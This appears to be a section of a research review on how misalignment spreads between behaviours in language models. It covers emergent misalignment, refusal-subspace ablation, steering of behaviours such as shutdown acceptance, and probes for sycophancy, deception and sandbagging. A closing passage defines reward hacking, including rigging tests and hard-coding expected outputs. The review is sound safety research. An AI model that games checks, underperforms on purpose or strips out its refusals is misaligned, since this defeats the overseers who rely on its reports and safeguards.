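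The overlap experiment compares test prompts with training prompts. Using the original model, the researchers found the 128 directions along which activations on the training prompts vary most. They then measured each test prompt's overlap, the fraction of its activation that lay in the subspace spanned by those directions. After fine-tuning, they measured how closely the shift in the test prompt's activation resembled the shifts on the training prompts. For last-token activations, a curve based on overlap accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in this resemblance in a middle layer and 26 per cent in the final layer. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens of the prompt, the figures were 25 and 18 per cent.

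Activations for prompts that overlap more with the training data therefore shift in a more similar way, at least at the last token. Random subspaces accounted for less than 10 per cent, but a subspace taken from unrelated prompts would be a stricter baseline. The experiment also measures only activations, and does not test whether the questions with the most similar shifts get the most harmful answers.

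### Harmless data that misfire nearby

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless answers that would be wrong in a neighbouring context. For example, the training data recommended sharing research data and open-source code, and the test questions concerned the personal data of mobile app users. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent. Training on the selection of farm animals by sex raised misaligned answers about gender equality among people from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent.

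The effect stayed mostly local, and none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 2 per cent of the time on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. According to Bakman and colleagues, the effect arose because the test questions had activations very similar to those of the training questions in the original model, so training shifted both in a similar way. Moving an activation in the direction of that shift triggered the unwanted behaviour.

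Closeness to the training data explains this case, whereas a common direction of misbehaviour does not, because nothing in the data is malicious. The case also favours the closeness view for two reasons. First, the researchers generated each test question to match a training example, with similar wording. Rewording the questions lowered the misalignment rate but left it well above its level before training, so shared vocabulary is only part of the explanation. Second, the habit that spreads is the one the model learned, such as sharing data freely, whereas emergent misalignment produces harms that are absent from the training set.

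### Same task or same topic

"Close" could mean that two prompts share a topic or that they ask for the same kind of response. To separate the two, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. In all three models they tried, misalignment spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, described the spread as transfer that depends on the structure of the data.

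This fits the format results of Li and colleagues, but Askin and colleagues did not measure whether prompts for the same task lie closer together in activation space. They also found higher misalignment rates for prompts that left more room for a harmful answer, so prompts differ in more than closeness.

The researchers repeated the test on a small language model that they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each sequence is a walk through a set of symbols. A topic fixes which symbols occur and how they follow one another, and a task is a rule for choosing the answer, such as "the last symbol". Every task has a second valid answer, such as "the first symbol", which the researchers labelled misaligned. This setup lets them control similarity, though it involves nothing harmful.

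In one experiment, researchers trained the model for ten steps to give the misaligned answer on a single task in a single topic. The rate of misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one almost unrelated to the training topic. On other tasks, the rise ranged from about zero to 78 points. The researchers attribute the larger rises to the fact that those tasks, like the trained one, select symbols by position or frequency. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the task with no rise also involves counting symbols. A second artificial dataset provides better evidence, because the researchers fixed the similarity of its tasks and topics in advance. Misalignment again spread further between similar tasks than between similar topics.

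The same small models also had a common direction. Adding it to the activations of an aligned model cut the share of aligned answers from 96 to 23 per cent, averaged over all tasks and topics. Transfer can therefore follow the structure of the tasks even in a network where a single direction induces the misbehaviour.

Another experiment shows a limit to any measure based only on prompts. The team used the same prompts to train student models to match the next-token probabilities of different misaligned teachers. Students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to more than 60 per cent of medical tutoring questions, compared with less than 10 per cent for students of a teacher misaligned on sports summaries. Distance from the training prompts was the same for all the students, so it cannot explain the difference, and the responses they learned to give must also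 matter.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi et al., 2026) considers the responses in the training data as well as the prompts, and explains transfer through superposition. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features cannot all be at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, training that moves activations one unit along one also moves them 0.3 units along the other. A harmful feature can therefore grow because it lies near the one that training strengthens. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Minegishi and colleagues compared training data, including responses, with a harmful direction and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes a model's answers towards harm. Their account combines parts of both views, since it measures closeness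 to a direction of misbehaviour rather than to a set of prompts.

### Where the two views disagree

Medical, financial and sports advice lie close together, so models trained on them should misbehave in similar ways whether or not a universal direction exists. Haseeb and Tahir found shared attention heads in models trained on these three kinds of data, so their result fits both views. A fourth model trained on insecure code would be more informative, because the same heads should appear again if all misbehaviour uses one mechanism.

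The views also differ over which test prompts will elicit misbehaviour. If only one direction matters, prompts should rank in roughly the same order of susceptibility after any harmful training. If closeness matters, the order should change with the dataset. One could test this by measuring each prompt's distance from both the medical and the code centroid, then checking whether each trained model's misbehaviour correlates better with distance from its own centroid than with distance from the other. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues compare each model only with its own training data, which leaves open how much of the correlation is specific to those data. Even a positive result would not show which of the behaviours that Domingues and colleagues distinguish a given prompt will elicit.

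The two views also differ on repair. If unwanted behaviour follows a common direction, good data on almost any subject should undo the damage, but if transfer depends on closeness, the good data must resemble the prompts that went wrong. Askin and colleagues found that further training on aligned answers from most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Bakman and colleagues found that mixing in up to four times as many general safety examples did not reliably reduce misaligned answers about privacy, but that examples from the affected domain did. Askin and colleagues applied the good data after the harmful training, while Bakman and colleagues added it during training on harmless data. The two teams also studied different faults, and general correction may work on a general readiness to give harmful advice but not on a sensible habit applied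 in the wrong place.

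## The view that overlap alone does not determine transfer

Two behaviours can share internal structure even when changing that structure affects only one of them. The third view of why unwanted behaviour spreads is that overlap lets one behaviour affect another, but the size of the effect also depends on how strongly the shared part influences the model's output.

### Overlap times decision coupling

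Suppose that the activations on task B all lie along one direction u_B, with length c. A later layer computes the output by reading another direction, w, so the output is w·h. In a chatbot, this output might be the preference for refusing a request over complying with it. Now ablate u_A, a direction found for task A. If all three directions have length one, the output on B changes by

−c × (u_A · u_B) × (u_A · w).

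The first product is the overlap between the tasks, measured as a cosine. The second is decision coupling, which measures how strongly the output depends on the ablated direction. Suppose the overlap is 0.5 and the coupling is 0.8 for A's direction and 0.1 for B's. Ablating A's direction lowers the output on B by 0.4c, while ablating B's direction lowers the output on A by only 0.05c, if activations on both tasks have the same length. This eightfold difference comes from the coupling, since the overlap is the same in both directions.

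With subspaces, even high overlap and high coupling do not guarantee that ablation has an effect. Suppose A's subspace is a plane, with w along one axis and B's activations along the other. The plane contains both, but B's activations are perpendicular to w, so removing them does not change the output.

In a real network, the formula is an approximation for small changes, where w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. It is not exact because the later layers do not respond to a single fixed direction.

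### Five kinds of refusal in six models

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* tests this view most directly. In six open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers used the two-dimensional subspaces described earlier to study five kinds of request: harmful acts such as violence, copyright infringement, sexual content, deception, and breaches of platform policy. They repeated the analysis in the three smallest models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) with eight categories of prompts from published jailbreak datasets and with sycophancy on five topics.

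The prompt tells the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY, and the researchers score the decision margin,

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

To find a decision subspace, they pool the contrast vectors from all five categories, compute the principal components and keep the two whose scores correlate most closely with μ. They remove this subspace before measuring overlap because every category ends in the same choice, which alone could make the categories look alike. Removing it reduced overlap in Llama-3-8B, but the average overlap rose from 0.25 to 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.30 to 0.33 in Mistral-7B, so the shared decision explains little of the overlap in those two models.

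The researchers then ablated one category's subspace at a time and measured how the margin μ changed on unseen requests from every category. Across the last 12 layers of the three smallest models, ablating a subspace changed the margin for its own category by 3.1 to 5.0 nats on average, depending on the model, and the margins for the other categories by 3.0 to 4.7 nats. The subspace extracted from requests about deception, for example, was hardly specific to deception. Weakening the ablation reduced both effects but did not make it more selective.

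Ablating a subspace affected its own category 147 to 319 times as much as ablating random planes did. Random planes are an easy baseline to beat, both here and for overlap, because activations have almost no component in them. A stricter baseline would be a plane in which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The effects were often lopsided. In the eighth layer from the output of Gemma-2-9B, the platform-policy and harmful-request subspaces had an overlap of 0.22. Ablating the platform-policy subspace lowered the refusal margin on harmful requests by 6.71 nats, which cuts the odds of REFUSE against COMPLY by a factor of about 800. Ablating the harmful-request subspace lowered the margin on platform-policy requests by only 0.21 nats, which cuts the odds by about a fifth. Deception and sexual content had the highest overlap in that layer, 0.69. Ablating the deception subspace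 lowered the margin on sexual content by 7.55 nats, but ablating the sexual-content subspace raised the margin on deception by 1.03 nats.

### How well overlap predicts the size of an effect

Across all pairs of categories and all layers, overlap correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B followed a different pattern. In the last 12 layers of the smaller models, the correlation was 0.43 for Llama-3-8B, 0.16 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 for Mistral-7B. Squaring these five correlations shows that overlap accounts for between 3 and 18 per cent of the variation in the size of the effect.

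The reported correlation may overstate the relationship between overlap and transfer, because overlap and effects both tend to be larger in the middle and late layers. Pooling the layers can therefore produce a positive correlation even if overlap does not distinguish between pairs within a layer. The correlation also depends on how many decision-related dimensions the researchers remove. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.54 when they removed one dimension, 0.43 with two, 0.32 with three and 0.02 with four. They chose to remove two partly because the correlation was strong at that setting, so the reported figure is not an independent test.

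A more basic problem is that the effect of ablation on other categories can depend mostly on which category's subspace is ablated. In the published results for the eighth layer from the output, ablating the platform-policy subspace in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin in the other four categories by between 6.71 and 8.73 nats, while ablating the harmful-request subspace lowered it by between 0.21 and 0.34. In a calculation from the 20 effects of one category on another, the choice of ablated subspace accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation. The figure is just as high in Mistral-7B but only about 20 per cent in Llama-3-8B, where the category under test matters more.

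In the decomposition of transfer given earlier, nearly all the variation in Gemma and Mistral comes from u(A), the general influence of the source, and almost none from g(A, B), the part specific to a pair. Overlap is a property of pairs, so there is very little variation for it to explain. Across the 20 effects in Gemma, the correlation between overlap and effect size is 0.29, but it drops to 0.07 after subtracting each source category's average from both. A developer who already knew that ablating a subspace has large side effects would learn almost nothing from overlap about where those effects occur.

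There is a likely reason for this pattern. The overlap score compares how contrast vectors vary around their average, but the ablation acts on the full activation, which includes a large component m common to all the prompts. If the activation on task B is m + c u_B, ablating u_A changes the output by

−(m · u_A)(u_A · w) − c(u_A · u_B)(u_A · w).

The first term does not depend on B. If m has a large component along u_A, the first term dominates and every category changes by about the same amount, whatever its overlap with A. The researchers also measured overlap after removing the decision-related variance, but they ablated subspaces extracted before that step. The overlap score therefore leaves out a part of each subspace that probably strongly affects refusal.

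### Does decision coupling explain the rest?

The researchers measured decision coupling as the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace, where a smaller angle means stronger coupling. They report that large effects occur mainly where overlap is high and the angle is small. For each category in two models, the table gives the smaller of the two principal angles and the average effect, in nats, that ablating the category's subspace has on the other four categories. All figures are for the eighth layer from the output.

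| Ablated subspace | Gemma-2-9B: angle | Gemma-2-9B: average effect | Mistral-7B: angle | Mistral-7B: average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37.2° | +3.2 | 71.6° | −1.5 |
| Platform policy | 49.0° | −7.8 | 64.5° | −15.2 |
| Harmful acts | 57.2° | −0.3 | 72.8° | −0.2 |
| Deception | 75.2° | −7.4 | 34.9° | −0.5 |
| Sexual content | 79.7° | +0.8 | 56.4° | −16.8 |

In Gemma and Mistral, the smallest angles did not go with the largest effects, as they would if coupling determined effect size. Gemma's deception subspace is close to perpendicular to its decision subspace, but ablating it had one of the two largest effects. In Mistral, the deception subspace has the smallest angle to the decision subspace, but ablating it had almost no effect. The five angles in Llama-3-8B are all between 6 and 10 degrees, too similar to explain the differences between its categories.

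The jailbreak prompts provide a clearer counterexample. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for non-violent crimes was only 10.1 degrees from the decision subspace, but ablating it changed the other categories' margins by no more than 1 nat. The sexual-content subspace overlapped with every other category by 0.10 or less, but ablating it lowered all their margins by 3.7 to 4.0 nats. The paper's account of the larger models is inconsistent, linking strong effects to large angles in one passage and to small angles in another.

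These results do not refute the idea behind decision coupling, because the angle is a poor estimate of u_A·w. The researchers chose the decision subspace by its correlation with the margin, and a component can correlate with a decision without influencing it. The angle also ignores how far activations extend along the shared direction. The gradient of μ with respect to the activation would avoid both problems. It measures influence directly, and its product with the ablated part of the activation gives a first-order prediction of the effect. Comparing that prediction with the measured effects would be a fairer test of the idea.

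The experiments provide good evidence that overlap is not enough to predict the side effects of an ablation, but much weaker evidence that decision coupling, as measured here, is the missing factor.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring another

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. Adding αu_A to an activation on B changes the output by α(u_A·w), where w is the direction that the output on B depends on. This is true regardless of how B's activations are distributed, so the cosine between u_A and u_B helps to predict the effect only if u_B resembles w.

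Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, preferring to stay in operation, preferring immediate rewards, and cooperating with other AI systems. For each behaviour, Raj computed a direction, the average difference between activations on answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Raj then added one behaviour's direction to a model's activations, scaled to a fifth of the length of a typical activation, and measured how much this changed the probability that the model would choose the answer showing another behaviour in a two-choice question. Testing 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements.

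The signed cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed change (permutation test, p ≈ 0.0002). When Raj ignored the signs of both quantities, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity is therefore somewhat useful for predicting whether steering will increase or reduce another behaviour, but almost no use for predicting the size of the change.

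For two single directions, the standard overlap score is the squared cosine. It ranks pairs in the same order as the absolute cosine, so it has the same rank correlation of 0.04. Squaring removes the sign of the cosine, which held nearly all the useful information in this experiment. Subspaces have no such simple sign, so a study that represents behaviours as subspaces needs another way to tell compatible changes from opposing ones.

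The failure to predict size may have at least two causes. The largest average change at any depth was only 3.6 percentage points, and noise accounts for more of the differences in size when changes are this small. The same push also moves probabilities near 0 or 1 less than those in the middle of the range. Repeating the analysis with a log-probability margin would avoid the second problem and show whether the unsigned correlation improves.

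Similarity is also a poor guide to how the size of effects differs between models. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models on prompts in one language with directions taken from another. The model whose directions were most similar across languages showed the smallest effects, partly because they had to steer it less strongly to preserve its other abilities.

### One task in different wordings

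Geometric similarity should predict transfer better within a single task than between tasks, because the source and the target require the same computation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a separate paper from the persona study, made a within-task comparison using function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt.

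Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each of 12 tasks, extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven for the same task. Over six models, this gave 4,032 ordered pairs of templates. The task alone accounted for 40 to 59 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. The cosine between the two vectors accounted for at most a further 1.1 percentage points.

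How well a vector worked on its own template was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on other templates. As with the ablations in Gemma and Mistral, the strength of the source mattered more than its similarity to the target. Preliminary work had been misleading because of its small sample. It covered three tasks and found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine similarity and transfer, which would mean that similar vectors transfer worse. With 12 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13.

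Vectors for the same task may all be fairly similar, which would narrow the range of cosines and make any correlation harder to detect. Despite this result, cosine may still help distinguish tasks that transfer from tasks that don't. In Zhao and Zhong's study of subliminal learning, cosine predicted transfer between traits much better. One of their two directions makes the model name the target trait, so it is probably closer to w than a direction that merely represents a behaviour. If that explains the better result, their measure already included decision coupling.

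### The search for a separate safety subspace

The studies so far in this section leave the weights unchanged. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied weight updates from fine-tuning in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether safety occupies its own subspace. If it did, a developer could protect that subspace while training the model on other things.

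They built two candidate safety subspaces, each from the main directions of a weight update. One update turns a base model into its aligned version, and the other comes from training the base model only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and calculated the share of each new update that lay in the candidate subspace.

The harmful updates were no more concentrated in the candidate subspaces than the mathematics updates were. In both cases, the share of the update inside a subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's number of directions, as it did for random subspaces. But keeping only the part of an update inside a candidate subspace generally preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part inside a random one, for mathematical ability as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that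 weight changes in the candidate subspaces strongly affect behaviour of any kind.

For harmfulness, at least, the candidate subspace had only a small advantage over the random controls. In Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning on the harmful answers raised the average harmfulness rating from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping three quarters of the directions gave a rating of 3.66 for the candidate subspace and about 3.55 for the two random controls. This gap suggests that directions differ in their influence, but it is a small one on which to base a general account of learning.

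In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether removing the safety-related part of an update would make it safer. They trained on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay in a candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and did less damage to mathematical ability, so targeting the candidate subspace brought no benefit.

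They also compared the harmful, mathematics and safety updates with each other. The harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar. Yet harmful and safety training have opposite effects on behaviour, and because overlap ignores sign, one might expect their updates to overlap strongly. Overlap therefore did not reflect an obvious relation between the two kinds of training.

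This evidence rules out a simple safety subspace made of the largest changes in an update, but not one defined by influence on behaviour. Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score, which is based on sensitive directions of this second kind, had some success after full fine-tuning. The two studies' differing results fit the view that influence matters as well as overlap, but the studies used different models and datasets. Computing both kinds of subspace for the same fine-tuned models would make the comparison much more useful.

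### What would carry over to training

Most of these studies edit activations in a fixed model, while a developer who wants to forecast emergent misalignment needs to know what happens when the weights change. Part of the argument should still apply, because the effect on B in the gradient formula for training is also a product, and activation overlap is only one of its factors. The general influence of the source may matter in training too, so studies of training should remove the averages for each source and target before concluding that overlap predicts transfer.

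The explanation of asymmetry in ablation experiments does not apply to fine-tuning. Swapping A and B changes the result of an ablation because only the coupling of the removed direction matters, but it leaves both factors in the gradient formula the same. For one small training step, the effects of A on B and of B on A can therefore differ only because the errors on A and B differ. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the platform-policy subspace had about 32 times as much effect on harmful requests as the reverse, but that is no reason to expect a similar ratio after fine-tuning. Longer training can create other asymmetries as the features change, which ablation experiments also do not measure.

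Studying a fixed model also cannot reveal which directions training will use. A behaviour may depend on a subspace that training on another task never changes, or training may create a new mechanism for the same behaviour. In Nadaf's persona experiments, there was a similar mismatch between the subspace that misaligned answers depended on and the weight changes that produced those answers.

The scores also limit the conclusions. A fall of 6.71 nats in the refusal margin turns a refusal into compliance if the margin started at 5, but not if it started at 10. The margin also measures only the choice between two labels, and a model that writes COMPLY may still give a harmless answer. To check how well two-choice results carry over to free text, Raj had another language model score written answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores changed as expected, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without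 steering and 2.77 when steered up, but steering hallucination in either direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

Researchers could test this view by fine-tuning models, which would take moderate resources. For each task, they would first choose a scalar output, such as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and record the activations h and the backpropagated signals δ in the original model. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt. Next, they would fine-tune a copy of the model on each task and measure transfer to all the others. They would then compare how well activation overlap alone, and the product of activation overlap and δ overlap, predict the part of transfer specific to each pair of tasks. If the product predicts it no better, δ overlap adds nothing useful to a forecast made before training.

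## Whether overlap between probes tracks behaviour

A probe's weights form a direction, so comparing the probes for two behaviours gives an estimate of how much their representations overlap. The comparison takes little compute and doesn't require fine-tuning a model on either behaviour. However, the estimate may not predict behaviour, because the network may not use the information a probe detects.

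### Three ways to compare two probes

The simplest measure is the plain cosine between the two lists of weights, w_A and w_B:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ × ‖w_B‖).

Researchers can also train a probe on task A and compute its AUROC on labelled examples from task B. Unlike the cosine, this transfer AUROC can change when the tasks are swapped.

The Mahalanobis cosine gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more:

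cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is −0.8, which suggests that their outputs are nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.83, because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first.

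The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples.

### Predicting a probe's score

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the two cosines as predictors of transfer AUROC. The researchers simulated labelled data in 500 to 1,000 dimensions, with most of the variance in a few of them. They trained one probe, constructed others at various angles to it, and scored them all on the same test set. Across five data distributions, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 95.7 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in AUROC, and the plain cosine explained 1.2 to 55.3 per cent.

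The result was similar in a real model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also included two kinds of lying, in which the model either changed its answer to agree with the user or answered after being told to play a dishonest person. Over all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. The probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the plain cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero. The model's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so differences between probes in the other dimensions barely affect their scores. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same strong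 linear relation in eight further conditions, across models, layers and concepts.

A figure of 98 per cent is less surprising than it looks. If w_B is the best least-squares probe for the labels in the test data, a little algebra gives

corr(A's score, label) = cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) × corr(B's score, label).

If B's score correlates with the label at 0.9 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.5, A's score correlates with the label at 0.45. The probes for Llama were logistic rather than least-squares, so the equation holds only approximately for them, but it still accounts for much of the fit. Computing the cosine also requires a probe for task B, which requires labels for B, and anyone with those labels can measure A's AUROC on B directly. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore explains well why some probes transfer, but it adds little for predicting whether a probe will transfer.

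More importantly, all these tests measure a probe's score, and none measures a change in a model's behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does suggest one link between the two. Probes trained on statements from four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The paper suggests that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, as earlier work reported. Supporting that explanation would require showing that models with a larger shift are also more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how they trained the probe.

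### A direction that the model never uses

Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates, a and b, which vary independently, and the model's output depends only on a. The value of b is 1 when a statement is a lie and −1 when it is true. A probe with weights (0, 1) detects every lie. Setting b to zero makes the probe useless but does not change any of the model's outputs.

If two tasks both encode their labels in b, their probes are identical, so the plain cosine, the Mahalanobis cosine and the transfer AUROC all equal 1, their maximum. But b has no influence on what the model does in either task.

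A direction that the model doesn't use can carry transfer once training starts to use it. In this example, the overlap h_A · h_B from the earlier formula for one training step with fixed features is a_A a_B + b_A b_B. The second product contributes even though the output ignored b before the step, because the step gives b a weight in the output. Removing b from the original model would not reveal this, so an ablation can underestimate transfer, just as a probe can overestimate it.

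A probe can also miss a direction that affects the model's output. Suppose the output depends on a in both tasks, and a carries some information about the label in each. If b predicts the label perfectly on task A but not at all on task B, the probe for A will rely on b and the probe for B on a. The plain cosine between the probes is zero, although removing a would change the model's behaviour on both tasks.

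### Older remedies

Researchers knew about the gap between reading information and using it well before anyone described emergent misalignment. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang addressed the risk that a probe learns the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They trained a second probe on a control task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them, and defined

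selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. A more recent control task, from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), assigns random labels based only on the activation's position in a chain of reasoning. Subtracting the control's AUROC from the real probe's shows what the real probe detects beyond position.

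The probe on b passes such a test easily. With enough examples, its accuracy is 100% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, which is the highest possible selectivity. Control tasks can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that probes detect in its activations. They removed a property, such as part of speech, and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it. In the example, this method would correctly show that b has no effect on the model's present output.

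Models also appear to carry information that their answers do not reflect. In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained probes to identify correct answers from the activations of 50 language models on three benchmarks. The probes were consistently at least as accurate as the models' own answers. Part of this advantage may come from training the probes on each benchmark, which lets them learn its peculiarities. The probes' subspaces were strongly aligned between unrelated models on the same benchmark but nearly perpendicular between benchmarks, which suggests that probe geometry depends heavily on the dataset.

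*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with similar ones. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, dividing the first coordinate by ten and multiplying the weights that read it by ten leaves every output unchanged. The equivalent probes then have weights (10, 3) and (10, −3), and their plain cosine rises from −0.8 to 0.83, while the Mahalanobis cosine stays at 0.83. The plain cosine, like the principal angles between subspaces, therefore depends on details of the network that don't affect what it computes.

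Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less of this freedom if they must be robust to noise in their weights. In the example, noise in a weight disturbs the output in proportion to the size of the coordinate that the weight multiplies, so an unnecessarily large coordinate makes the network less robust. Their analysis doesn't show how close large language models are to this robust case, where representations would be a better guide to function.

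### Which probe directions generalise

A probe can fail on a new dataset even when the behaviours in the old and new datasets share structure in the model's activations. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five sycophancy datasets using activations from Llama-3.2-3B. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. They then told the model to play sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and blunt ones, such as a critic, and found the three directions along which its average activations for these characters varied most. Probes restricted to these three directions transferred better between the clusters, so at least some of the failure came from the original probes rather than a lack of shared structure.

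Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect different states in the model or an artefact of how they chose the characters. That choice cannot be the whole cause, since the clusters already appear with ordinary probes. The datasets are a more likely source of artefacts, because three of the five come from the same benchmark. The test sets also have only 22 to 40 examples each. For a probe at chance on 40 balanced examples, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.09, so only large differences between pairs of datasets are reliable.

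Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a few activation directions can carry information about deception in quite different situations. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They then searched the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations for those that helped most on each new dataset. Retraining the probe on 8 to 15 of these components, still using only role-playing labels, raised the AUROCs to 0.93 and 0.83. Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached 0.94 and 0.87.

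The search used labels from the new datasets to choose components, so it shows that shared directions exist but not how to find them in advance. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe worked no better than using all of its information. Keeping the components that a language model judged to describe something general worked better on insider trading (0.88) but only slightly better on sandbagging (0.66).

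*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* supports the same conclusion. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, but a single probe trained on all the domains worked well on each. Poor transfer between probes is therefore weak evidence that the activations share no information, although good transfer is evidence that they share some. None of these three studies fine-tuned a model on one form of sycophancy or deception to see whether another form increased.

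### The best direction for reading is rarely the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested more directly whether a good probe identifies a direction that affects behaviour. They compared a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations on positive and negative examples, Σ_W is the covariance within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w_λ points along the mean difference. As λ gets smaller, the direction avoids coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons, which makes it a better probe up to a point.

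The researchers tested how well each direction detected a concept and how well it steered the model, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probes detected the concepts with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probe had 21 to 64 per cent as much steering effect as the mean difference for truthfulness and about the same effect for sentiment, so the gap depends on the concept. Neither concept is a form of misbehaviour, but the results are evidence against assuming that a direction controls a behaviour because it detects it.

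Their algebra also helps to explain why the Mahalanobis cosine contains no information about decision coupling. For an ideal probe, Σw_B points along Δμ_B, the mean difference for task B. The numerator w_AᵀΣw_B is then proportional to w_A · Δμ_B, which is how much A's score changes when an activation moves from the mean of B's negative examples to the mean of its positive examples. The direction that the model's own output depends on does not appear in the measure.

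In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a direction that detected truth in every domain steered Llama-3.1-8B away from correct answers on factual questions. It lowered the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.07, whereas truth directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are tiny, changing the odds by 5 to 7 per cent, and the researchers note that factual questions favour directions drawn from factual data.

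### Detectors and spillover in reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's check without doing the task as intended. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied three forms of it: sycophancy, length bias (padding answers) and code gaming (manipulating the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs). The study measured both how well detectors transfer between these forms and how much training a model on one form increases the others, a comparison few studies allow.

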